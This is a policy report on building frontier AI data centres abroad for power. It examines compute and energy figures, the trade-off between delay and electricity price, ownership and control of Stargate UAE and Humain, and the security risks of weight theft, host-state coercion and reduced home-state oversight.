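# Building frontier AI data centres abroad for power, and the security risks

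## What it means to site frontier compute abroad

A data centre is a building or campus that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest ones for artificial intelligence (AI) hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and draw as much electricity as a city. The United States has more of this computing capacity, or compute, than any other country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 54% of the world total. Since 2025, however, the companies that develop frontier models (those among the most capable of their time) and their partners have announced very large sites in countries that can supply electricity quickly. The best known are Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, Stargate Norway and the campuses of the state-owned company Humain in Saudi Arabia.

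Announcements of frontier AI data centres abroad usually give only a name, a country and a number of megawatts. Nobody can work out from these what the machines will do, who will control them or even how much electricity the site will use.

### Weights, training and inference

A model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model. Computers run it on enormous amounts of text and other data, measure its errors, adjust the weights slightly and repeat the process for weeks or months. The trained weights are stored as a file. A trillion weights, at one byte each, take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying for the training, if they have the chips.

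Running a finished model is called inference. A user sends a question, and the chips compute the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chips need the model's weights in memory to do this, so every site that runs the model holds a working copy of it.

Developers also run models for their own purposes, such as to test unreleased versions, generate artificial training data and have models work on experiments. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) groups this research inference with training, as part of developing frontier models, and treats inference for users separately. The grouping makes sense because research may involve a developer's newest and least protected ideas, while a model that serves the public is already on sale. Research inference also overlaps with training, since much of the computation in reinforcement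 learning, a training stage in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to the results, is itself inference.

AI developers use much of their research compute for work other than the final training runs that produce released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. They estimate that final runs made up 23% of this spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. These estimates cover spending at only three companies, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs may account for a larger share of the calculations performed than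 of the money spent. Still, a rule that covered only final training runs would miss most of a developer's research computing.

The split of compute between developing models and serving users is less settled. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts OpenAI's split at roughly even in 2025, with a larger share going to development in 2024. Brookings reports conflicting views of the trend. The International Energy Agency says energy use has already moved decisively towards inference, and the consultancy McKinsey expects inference to overtake training from 2027. The Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, however, found the direction unclear, because rising demand may also lead developers to train larger models.

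Uptime Institute's *Choosing an AI training venue* (2026) notes that training hardware has no other use except inference. A tenant can therefore switch between the two after the site is built, and the change would not be visible from outside. This makes it harder to judge a particular site.

### Distance from users

One commercial argument for building data centres in the Gulf is that they could serve users in Africa and India with shorter delays, or lower latency. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in May 2025 that the United Arab Emirates wanted to offer such services. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a question and its answer spend at least 0.13 seconds in transit between Texas and Abu Dhabi, which are some 13,000 kilometres apart. Between Mumbai and Abu Dhabi, they spend about 0.02 seconds. Actual delays are longer because cables take detours.

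Users don't wait for responses from a model while it is being trained, so delays on outside networks don't matter, according to Uptime Institute, and training can take place in remote locations far from the model's eventual users. The consultancy Analysys Mason (2025) notes that delays between sites do matter if a developer splits one run across them, because the machines must keep exchanging results. This gives developers a reason to put a large run at a single site, which then needs a great deal of power. Distance from users matters just as little for most research inference.

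Running inference near users does speed up responses, though by less than one might think. In *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) sent very short prompts to a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, from seven of Amazon's cloud regions to six, and measured how long the first token took to arrive. They sent 40 requests every 15 minutes for three days in August 2025 and again in January 2026, collecting over 900,000 samples. The typical request was fastest when the model ran in the user's own region. But for users in London, northern Virginia and Oregon, the delay that one request in twenty exceeded was lowest when the request went to another continent. This is probably because requests had to wait for busy chips. Martin and Dogar could not observe the inside of Amazon's service, but in the second round they also timed the network connections, which stayed steady while response times fluctuated.

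Their test used a tiny prompt and a small model and timed only the first token, so the network's share of the delay was about as large as it can be. A large model takes far longer to compute a long answer, which makes distance matter less. Cisco's *A Day in the Life of a Prompt* acknowledges that computing time has dominated delay so far, but predicts that the network's share will rise as AI agents make many calls in sequence to complete one request. Cisco sells networking equipment, so it has an interest in that forecast, but the reasoning is sound, since twenty calls in a row across 13,000 kilometres add at least 2.6 seconds.

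*AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (2026) turns these differences into a formal model. Requests that need an immediate reply stay local, those that can bear a moderate delay go to regional hubs, and those that can wait go wherever energy is favourable. Moving the work is less worthwhile when a task carries a lot of stored context, when sending data out costs more than is saved on energy, or when the law restricts where the data may go. The model has not yet been tested against measured delays, but it helps in assessing the arguments for a foreign site. A wish to serve Indian or Gulf customers quickly can justify running some inference for users in Abu Dhabi, but training and research there need another reason, such as power or money.

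### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and PUE

A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which equipment draws electricity, and a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW). A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount of electricity that equipment drawing one megawatt uses in an hour, and a million megawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh). Power lines and power stations have to be large enough to supply the megawatts a data centre draws, while its annual electricity bill depends on the megawatt-hours it uses. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's whole computing fleet stood at 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million average American homes and roughly three times as much as a year earlier.

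About 41% of a site's electricity reaches the AI chips, based on Epoch AI's estimates for a recent generation of Nvidia hardware at peak operation. In these estimates, the servers draw 1.53 times as much power as the AI chips inside them. All the computing equipment, including the network between servers, draws 1.14 times as much as the servers. The whole facility, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses, draws 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment, and therefore 2.44 times as much as the chips.

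A data centre's IT load is the power drawn by all its computing equipment. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE), a measure that dates from 2006, is the whole site's energy use divided by that of the computing equipment. IEEE's *Power Usage Effectiveness* describes a PUE of 1.0 as the theoretical ideal, in which all the energy goes to computing, storage and networking.

Take a site with 200 MW of computers, the size planned for the first phase of Stargate UAE, and assume a PUE of 1.18:

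- 200 MW × 1.18 = 236 MW for the whole site
- 236 MW × 8,760 hours in a year = 2,067,360 MWh, or about 2.1 TWh

The second line assumes that every computer runs at full load all year. At an average load of 80% and the same PUE, the site would use about 1.65 TWh a year, but it would still need a supply capable of delivering the full 236 MW.

The assumed PUE of 1.18 is good but realistic. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an industry average of 1.52, or 1.36 when weighted by facility size, and reports that new, very large facilities routinely achieve 1.3 or lower. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites an average of 1.09 across Google's data centres in 2025. It also distinguishes the usual annual average from a peak figure, which is the ratio of the site's total power capacity to that of its computers and has to cover the hottest days. Epoch AI assumes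 a peak of 1.2 at the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere. At 1.4, the same 200 MW of computers would need a supply of 280 MW. That is 44 MW more than at 1.18, and supplying it would take as much equipment as a sizeable power plant.

Announcements often give a data centre's power without specifying whether the figure covers only the IT equipment or the whole facility. When two buildings were operating at Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus still under construction, Epoch AI recorded 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW for the whole facility.

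### The parties at a site

The law firm Foley's *2026 Data Center Survey Report* (2026) sorts the industry into financiers, developers, equipment providers, operators and tenants. Its "developers" secure land and permits and manage construction. "Builder" is a clearer word for them, because "developer" could be mistaken for a company that develops AI. The operator runs the facility daily, and the tenant rents the computing capacity. Each site also has a landowner and an electricity supplier.

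The owner of the chips in Epoch AI's records is "not necessarily the owner or operator of the facility". At Abilene, for example, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Computing equipment also accounts for most of the cost of a site. Epoch AI's cost model puts each gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks. For a 200 MW site, that means about $5.2 billion for computing equipment and $2.4 billion for everything else. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so an AI developer at a foreign site is likely to be a tenant whose rights depend on its contract.

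Two governments can claim authority over these companies. The host state, where the data centre is, can claim it over what happens on its territory, and the home state, where the developer is based, can claim it over its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. Richardson and colleagues, who set out both principles, stress that a legal claim does not amount to control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between the states. The operator's nationality can matter a good deal because a government can give orders to a company based at home. In the researchers' sample of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total value. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf agreements, and they could not identify an operator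 for 53% of the projects.

Suppose an American AI developer announces "an American data centre" with 200 MW of computers in the fictional country of Marania. Either of the following arrangements would fit that description.

| Party | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Maranian state, on a long lease | Maranian state company |
| Builder | American contractor | Maranian state company |
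| Chip owner | American cloud company | Maranian state company |
| Operator | American cloud company, with its own staff | Maranian state company, with local staff |
| Tenant | The AI developer, for the whole site | The AI developer for half, Maranian ministries for the rest |
| Electricity supplier | National grid | Maranian state company's own gas plant |

Under A, an American company decides who enters the machine hall and who holds the administrators' passwords. Marania can still send police to the gate or cut off grid power. Under B, the people with physical access work for a Maranian state company, which also runs the power plant and will decide who gets the chips when the lease ends. The developer controls its own software and can decline to send the weights of its best models there. The United States can attach terms to the export of the chips and can regulate the developer, but it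 has no American operator on site to instruct.

Real sites tend to fall between the two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* names the Abu Dhabi company G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user, while The Decoder reported that OpenAI and Oracle would operate the site. Outsiders often cannot fill in the whole table because companies keep many of these arrangements secret.

### The judgement to be made

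Governments, developers and investors have to decide whether a given kind of work may run at a given site, and on what conditions, because the question of whether frontier compute should go abroad at all is too coarse to be useful. Brookings, whose project has funding from Google.org, frames the problem in nearly the same way and expects the answer to vary with the operator, the workload and the host state's alignment with the United States. Answering customers' questions with a released model under arrangement A is a very different proposal from testing an unreleased model under arrangement B, even if both provide the same amount of power.

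Four risks enter into the decision:

- Someone could steal the model's weights, over the network or with help from inside the building; specialists grade defences against this on a scale of five security levels.
- An armed attacker could damage the data centre, or the power lines and cables that it depends on.
- The host state could use its laws, its police or its hold over the electricity supply to obtain data or political concessions.
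- The home state could find it harder to see what a developer does at the site, or to make it stop.

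## Checking whether power is the real reason to leave

The usual argument for building frontier data centres abroad is that American grids can't supply enough electricity in time. Developers want gigawatts within two or three years, but power plants and transmission lines often take longer. In late 2024, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, cited a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that AI data centres would need 130 GW more power worldwide by 2030, while American generation would grow by only 30 GW. This compares the whole world's demand with one country's supply, so we can't use it to estimate how much computing would have to leave the United States.

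### RAND's forecast and the figures since

In January 2025 Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim made the argument more fully in *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, published by the research organisation RAND. They assumed that the supply of AI chips would keep growing exponentially and calculated how much power the chips would need. RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) gives the results as 10 GW of additional capacity in 2025, 68 GW in total by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. They also extrapolated the growth of training runs and projected a need for 1 GW at a single site by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* quotes their warning that power shortages and slow permits could drive American companies abroad.

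The forecast for 2025 was of the right order of magnitude. International Energy Agency figures in TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* show that electricity use by all data centres rose 17% that year to 485 TWh. That increase of about 70 TWh equals an average draw of 8 GW. The 8 GW includes ordinary data centres, but the capacity needed is also higher than the average draw.

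RAND's forecast of 327 GW of AI capacity in 2030 now looks far too high. Even at half load, that capacity would use about 1,430 TWh a year, whereas the agency expects all data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, an average of 108 GW. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that AI would need just over 100 GW worldwide by 2030, with more than 50 GW of it in the United States. However, Epoch AI's range of 4 to 16 GW for the largest single training runs is consistent with RAND's 8 GW. The pressure to find a few enormous sites may therefore be real even if total demand falls well short of RAND's forecast.

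Chips may also run out before power does. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) finds that power was the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production became the tightest in 2026. The head of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, expects supply to catch up with demand only in 2027. Building abroad does not relieve a chip shortage, although the two shortages are linked, since a company that expects to lack power will order fewer chips.

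### What slows American sites

American data centres used more than 200 TWh in 2025, or 4.8% of national demand, up from 76 TWh in 2018, according to *AI for AI* (2026). *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) cites three scenarios from the Electric Power Research Institute, in which American data centres' peak load rises from 21–22 GW in 2024 to 45, 71 or 94 GW by 2030.

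Estimates of the resulting shortfall vary widely. S&P Global estimates that the US has about 70 GW of spare generating capacity in the tightest hours, compared with some 85 GW of requests from new data centres by 2030. It expects grid limits to make the real problem worse than that 15 GW gap. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, projects that the grid will need 103 to 197 GW more at peak by 2030 for all purposes. RAND later estimated, according to TechRepublic, that planned projects would add only 82 GW of dependable capacity by then, after allowing for cancellations, retirements and plants that can't run when needed. The last two estimates together imply a shortfall of 21 to 115 GW, though they may not count capacity in the same way.

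Data centre developers' requests for power are a poor guide to demand because developers often ask in several places. *AI for AI* cites about 100 GW of planned data centre capacity in Texas, but the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, includes only 23 GW of data centre load in its projection for 2035. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) quotes industry insiders as saying that two-thirds of requests "vanish" when developers have to pay to stay in line.

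Real projects still have to wait to join the grid. Before a large power plant or data centre can connect, the grid operator studies its effects and decides what upgrades it requires. Projects awaiting this process form the interconnection queue. For new American power plants above 20 MW, Phillips-Robins and colleagues give a median wait of 30 months for approval in 2024 and a further 35 months before commercial operation. Texas connects projects in two to three years, compared with a typical five to seven elsewhere. This is because ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, lets generators connect before it has finished upgrading the lines and cuts their output when the lines are full.

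Equipment causes delays too. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, says it has sold out through 2028. But turbine makers sell worldwide, so a developer that goes abroad to use a new gas plant may face the same shortage.

Local opposition is harder to measure. Brookings reports that some counties already have moratoria on new data centres and that statewide moratoria are advancing in some legislatures with support from both parties. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that legislators have proposed blocking new data centres even in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, which have welcomed them, but think the broadest bans are unlikely to pass. Developers have so far avoided hostile places by moving to friendlier states, which makes Texas especially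 important. A long halt to new connections there would strengthen the case for leaving more than moratoria in many smaller markets would.

### Getting power without leaving

A developer can avoid the queue by generating electricity on site ("behind the meter"), usually with gas turbines or engines. The appendices to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) report that, among 20 large American projects tracked by Epoch AI, those that got most of their power on site took an average of 13 months to start operating, against 25 months for those that relied on the grid. Carnegie suspected that the sample favoured unusually fast projects and that queues had since lengthened, so it raised its final estimates to 18 months for on-site power and 30 months for the grid.

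On-site gas costs more per kilowatt-hour than grid power in most markets and pollutes the surrounding area. It also needs spare generators because it has no grid to back it up. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* warns that shortages of electrical equipment affect on-site plants as well as the grid. Most operators regard on-site gas as a temporary source until they get a grid connection, and it has worked best for sites of a few hundred megawatts.

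Nscale, the British company building at Narvik in Norway, is now planning a much larger campus in the United States. In March 2026 it announced that it was buying the Monarch campus in Mason County, West Virginia. Data Centre & Network News' *Nscale, Microsoft partner on large-scale campus in West Virginia* describes a letter of intent with Microsoft for 1.35 GW of computing, in phases from late 2027, and plans for up to 2 GW of gas generators by mid-2028. The campus would be able to run without the local grid and could eventually grow beyond 8 GW.

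Those dates are uncertain. Nscale's power chief told Ross, in *Construction ‘weeks away,’ Mason County data center operational in early 2027*, that the first phase would be running early that year, but Sævold (2026), in *Aker-selskap bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd*, gives the end of 2027. In September, Jenkins (2026) reported in *Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon* that the builders were about to move from preparing the site to putting up buildings. Still, a company with a site in Norway has concluded that it can obtain gigawatts in West Virginia. Its chief executive attributed the purchase mainly to demand, saying in Nscale (2026) that AI infrastructure belongs where the customers are, and that many of them are in the United States.

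Data centres can also connect sooner if they agree to use less power when the grid is strained. Grid operators plan for a few peak hours, so most lines and plants have spare capacity the rest of the time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 GW of new data centres if the centres cut their grid demand 1% of the time, about 88 hours a year. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) cites a similar estimate of roughly 100 GW for the United States alone. A training run can pause and resume from a saved copy, so it suits this arrangement better than a service with users waiting.

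Changes to the rules could free up more power. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that faster permits, better use of existing connections and lines, and wider use of backup generators could together unlock 92 to 297 GW by 2030. The largest gains, 65 to 130 GW, would come from reforming the connection process, for example by letting new plants share the connections of old ones. A developer can't count on this power when choosing a site today, because the range is wide and, according to RAND, the reforms depend on one another.

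Brookings notes that the United States already has one of the fastest times to power in the world. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly estimate that a 100 MW data center takes 22 months from project approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany, averaging grid and on-site power. The Emirates' two-month lead is too small to matter much, especially since the figure predates the war with Iran and the researchers have only moderate-to-low confidence in their estimates outside the United States.

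The Emirates may have a larger advantage at sites of several gigawatts. Officials there can order state-owned utilities to prioritise AI, whereas an American project may need agreement from several utilities, regulators and landowners. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Transformer in 2024 that the United States could probably build only a few 5 GW data centres by 2030, even with government help. If Monarch reaches 2 GW on schedule, his estimate will look too pessimistic.

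### Price against delay

Cheap electricity is a weaker reason to move than early electricity. Take a cluster that draws 1 GW all year and costs $30 billion, and suppose its owner writes off the cost evenly over five years:

- 1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 billion kWh a year, so each cent per kWh is worth $87.6 million a year.
- A site where electricity is 5 cents cheaper saves $438 million a year, or $2.19 billion over five years.
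- $30 billion ÷ 60 months = $500 million of the cluster's life lost for each month it waits.

A delay of 4.4 months would cancel five years of cheaper electricity. On these assumptions, speed outweighs price.

A cost of $30 billion makes sense only if it includes the chips. Epoch AI's cost model gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $12 billion for everything except servers and networks. At a PUE of 1.27, a site drawing 1 GW has about 0.79 GW of IT power and costs $30 billion. Without the servers and networks, it would cost about $9.5 billion.

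The distinction can reverse the result. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a late site may have no idle chips. If the owner writes off the remaining $9.5 billion over 20 years, a month's delay wastes only about $39 million. Five years of electricity at 5 cents less per kilowatt-hour would then make up for 55 months of delay, so price would matter more than speed.

But an owner that waits also loses income from the cluster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues include this loss in their financial model, which also assumes that the owner buys chips later if the site is late. For a 100 MW American site, a one-year delay lowers the site's lifetime value by about $550 million, compared with $441 million for a doubling of electricity prices. Scaled up to 1 GW, the delay costs around $460 million a month, close to the figure from the simple calculation with chips included.

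| What the calculation counts | Cost of one month's delay at 1 GW | Delay that cancels a 5-cent saving over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster, with chips, over 5 years | $500 million | 4.4 months |
| Site without chips, over 20 years | $39 million | 55 months |
| Lost value in the Carnegie model, scaled up | $460 million | 4.8 months |

In the Carnegie model, building sooner is still worth more than cheaper electricity, but the gap is smaller than it appears in the table because a developer pays for a site's electricity for much longer than five years. Over the twelve-year life the model assumes, the 5-cent saving totals $5.3 billion before discounting, which would offset the loss from almost a year's delay. The model also relies on uncertain revenue forecasts. While chips are scarce, a developer whose building is late may be able to install its chips elsewhere, which reduces the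 loss.

The same calculation supports paying more for power at home. If on-site gas gets an American cluster running a year sooner, the time is worth about $5.5 billion at 1 GW. Paying 5 cents more per kWh during that year would cost $438 million, and paying double for the turbines would add about $1.7 billion. Agreeing to switch off for 1% of the year would waste about $60 million worth of the cluster's life each year, as much as a delay of three or four days. A developer therefore has good reason to try on-site gas and agreed shutdowns before going abroad for power, unless it can't get turbines or permits.

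The Emirates' two-month lead would be worth about $0.9 billion at this scale, but war could easily erase it. In one scenario, Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that the conflict delays projects there by six months and raises construction and insurance costs. Returns in the Emirates then fall from 3.5% above the American level, as in their main estimate, to 1.7% below it.

### Motives other than electricity

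Besides power, the most obvious attraction is money. Several frontier developers depend on private capital, and Brookings notes that Gulf governments have invested their sovereign wealth in AI infrastructure. A developer may accept a Gulf site as part of a wider financial relationship. But Gulf investors don't always require a Gulf site. Transformer described a $100 billion alliance that included Abu Dhabi's MGX fund and planned facilities both in the United States and overseas.

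Gulf governments can also approve projects quickly and override local objections. This advantage is easy to confuse with having more electricity, because both let a data centre open sooner. An American site with gas generators ready to install but no air permit is held up by permitting rather than a shortage of power, and building in another state might solve its problem. OpenAI's project in Abilene, Texas, received its first permit for on-site turbines within two weeks of applying.

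Some customers need computing in their own country or region. Privacy and data laws may require it, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, and some future services may need very short delays. These reasons apply only to inference for users.

The American government also has diplomatic reasons to support building in the Gulf. Supplying chips and building data centres can tie Gulf states to American technology, while refusing might push them towards China. According to Transformer, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman reportedly discussed building in the Emirates before Donald Trump returned to office, but turned to American sites when officials in Washington objected. In May 2025 Trump announced agreements for frontier data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. American grids can't have changed much in the months between, so Washington's change of policy explains the timing better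 than a shortage of power does.

### Telling the motives apart

The best evidence that a developer is going abroad for power would be its offers from an American utility and an on-site gas supplier, with firm dates, megawatts and prices, shown alongside the foreign offer. Power would be a convincing reason if the foreign site could deliver the same capacity a year earlier, but not if the difference were two months or the developer had never asked for an American offer.

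Contract terms would help identify motives other than power. An investment conditional on building in the host state suggests that the developer is going there for capital, while capacity reserved for local ministries and companies suggests local demand or diplomacy. A site meant mainly for training or research, which need not be near users, is more consistent with seeking power. Developers and governments publish few of these terms, so officials who review a proposal should ask for them.

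Later decisions would also help show whether power was the reason. A developer that went abroad for power should lose interest if the foreign connection is delayed or an American one comes early. If it carries on anyway, it probably has another reason to be there.

Data centre construction shows little sign of an exodus so far. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) projects that North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific will hold more than 90% of new AI computing capacity between 2025 and 2030. The Gulf and everywhere else would share less than 10%, but the total is so large that this could still include several frontier campuses.

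## Who owns, runs and uses the Gulf campuses

The largest plans for AI data centres in the Gulf add up to more than 11 GW, almost six times the capacity of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi is planned to reach 5 GW, and Humain, a Saudi state company, plans more than 6 GW by 2034. Construction has started on only a small part of this capacity.

A figure in megawatts can describe any of four stages in a project's life:

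- Announced capacity is a target that a company or government has named.
- Contracted capacity has a binding deal behind it, to build the site, supply its chips or rent its computers.
- Capacity under construction has builders at work.
- Running capacity has chips with power, doing work for someone.

Headlines tend to use the largest figure. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador to the United States, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the 5 GW campus was under construction, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). At the time, there was public evidence of building work for about 200 MW, or 4% of the total. It helps to list the four figures for each project in a table, along with its owner, operator, tenant and intended work, because any blank cells show what to ask about.

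### The 5 GW campus and its 1 GW first phase

The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for up to 5 GW of data centres on about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Everything beyond the first phase "remains on paper", according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), and Emirati officials are considering spreading it across the country to protect it from attack.

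Officials and journalists have also used "first phase" for different amounts of capacity. In June 2026, Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) cited officials who expected a first phase of 500 MW by the end of the year. G42, Al Otaiba and the construction company ALEC put the first part at 200 MW. Satellite images support the lower figure. In November 2025 Epoch AI saw two partly built data centres of about 100 MW each and no clear sign of others. It expects those two to take about a year and a half to build, so the three more needed to reach 500 MW would have been hard to start and finish by the end of 2026.

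Reports also differ on what a cost of $30 billion covers. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, gives it as the cost of the 1 GW Stargate UAE. Cabral's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* instead describes the project as 5 GW. It quotes the minister, Omar Al Olama, as saying in January 2026 that a campus "larger than Monaco" would cost more than $30 billion, up from an estimate of around $20 billion the previous spring.

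Al Olama was probably giving the price of Stargate UAE alone while describing the land for the whole campus. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE will cost $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW and $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt, including chips. At the same rate, the 5 GW campus would cost about $190 billion. Even without servers and networks, it would cost about $60 billion under Epoch AI's general cost model.

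### Whether the first 200 MW is running

The first 200 MW was probably not yet running in late November 2026, although the evidence is thin. Workers began clearing land for the two buildings in June 2025, a month after the partners announced the project. That October, G42 promised the 200 MW for 2026 and the full gigawatt within three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). In December, the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala narrowed the date for the first phase to the third quarter of 2026.

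Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate* reports that ALEC told investors it had put up the structures by February 2026 and was well into the mechanical, electrical and plumbing work. In May Al Otaiba said that the first advanced chips had arrived in the country and that the 200 MW would come online "very soon". The chips' arrival does not show that they had been installed or switched on. The third quarter passed without any clear report of an opening, and in October The National said it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed.

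Epoch AI's record of the site, last updated on 23 November, lists it as under construction with 0 MW running, but the record's newest satellite image is a year old. Epoch AI expects the 200 MW to start in December 2026, based largely on a comparison with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were going up faster. The Ajman site is due in December 2026, after a delay of more than a year. A new satellite image or a clear statement from OpenAI would be better evidence than this comparison.

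Epoch AI's median date for the full gigawatt is January 2028, earlier than G42's promised date of about October 2028. Epoch AI assumes that builders started on eight more buildings around the end of 2025 or soon after, but it has no images from that time to confirm this. G42's date seems safer to plan around.

### Who controls Stargate UAE

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42. G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centres is developing the site. Oracle may own some of the chips alongside G42, since Epoch AI says reported export terms let "G42 and/or Oracle" acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

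That is about as many chips as the first 200 MW needs. The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* cites an estimate by the analyst firm TrendForce, which starts from the power drawn by one of Nvidia's 72-chip servers:

- 200 MW ÷ 140 kW per server = about 1,400 servers
- 1,400 servers × 72 chips = about 100,000 chips

OpenAI is expected to use the site and is also due to operate it with Oracle, but "operate" could mean several things. Khazna might control the building's power, cooling and doors while the American companies run the servers and software. The site would then combine the two arrangements in fictional Marania, since companies from the host state would build it and probably own the chips, but American companies would operate the computers. Whether Khazna's staff can enter the machine hall unaccompanied matters more for security than which company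 is named as the operator in the press release.

The rest of the campus could have other tenants. In October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with companies including Google, Microsoft and AMD, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Those talks might not lead to contracts, and the plan for the campus has changed since.

| | UAE-US AI Campus | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|
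| Announced | 5 GW, including Stargate UAE | 1 GW |
| Contracted | Unknown beyond Stargate UAE | Construction of the first 200 MW |
| Under construction | Only the part in Stargate UAE | 200 MW |
| Running | 0 MW | Probably 0 MW in late November 2026 |
| Owner | G42 leads the project | G42, probably including the chips |
| Operator | Unknown beyond Stargate UAE | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Tenant | Unknown beyond OpenAI | OpenAI |
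| Intended work | AI services for the UAE and other countries | Connecting Emirati users to advanced models; other work unspecified |

### What the UAE promised about China

The United States used to restrict the UAE's access to advanced chips because of the country's close ties to China. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology. The state made this promise, but it also concerns G42, because one of the UAE's most senior security officials controls the company.

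Reuters does not say which ties G42 itself had, or which it had to give up. Cutting AI ties could mean removing Chinese equipment from data centres, selling shares in Chinese companies, ending joint research or turning away Chinese customers. These steps guard against different dangers. For example, removing equipment closes a possible way into the network, while turning away customers stops Chinese companies from renting American chips that they may not be able to buy. G42 could have done only one of these and still say that it had reduced its ties.

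Al Otaiba said in May 2026 that the UAE was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. An ambassador's assurance to an American audience is weak evidence by itself. Anyone assessing the site should ask for the written undertaking, a list of the Chinese equipment, investments and customers that G42 has given up, and the name of whoever checked.

### Humain's owners and its targets

Humain's owners are both arms of the Saudi state. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), a sovereign wealth fund, holds 51%, and the oil company Saudi Aramco holds 49%. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has chaired Humain since its launch in May 2025. Aramco paid about $2.6 billion in cash for its stake and is also contributing AI, computing and digital assets, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). The two owners announced on 1 November 2026 that the purchase was complete.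 It gave Humain money and a large customer but left the Saudi government in control.

Humain is aiming for 1.7 GW of data centre capacity in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, Aramco's cash would pay for about 70 MW, including chips, while 3 GW would cost about $114 billion. Humain therefore wants to sign up customers first and use their contracts to attract loans and outside investors, as its chief executive, Tareq Amin, explained in EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). Most of the customers it needs to meet its targets have not signed yet. Humain is also setting up a data centre fund that seeks an initial $2.5 billion, and it plans a separate fund for chips.

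The largest building contract in these reports is for 250 MW and is worth 8.8 billion riyals (about $2.3 billion), according to EnterpriseAM, which says the contractor, Al Moammar Information Systems, has begun work. That is a little over $9 billion per gigawatt, so the price almost certainly excludes the chips. Humain and Center3, a subsidiary of the telecoms company STC, have also hired builders for the first phase of a data centre in Riyadh, under a contract worth an estimated $200 million. Another 100 MW is under construction at Oxagon, an industrial zone in the planned city of Neom.

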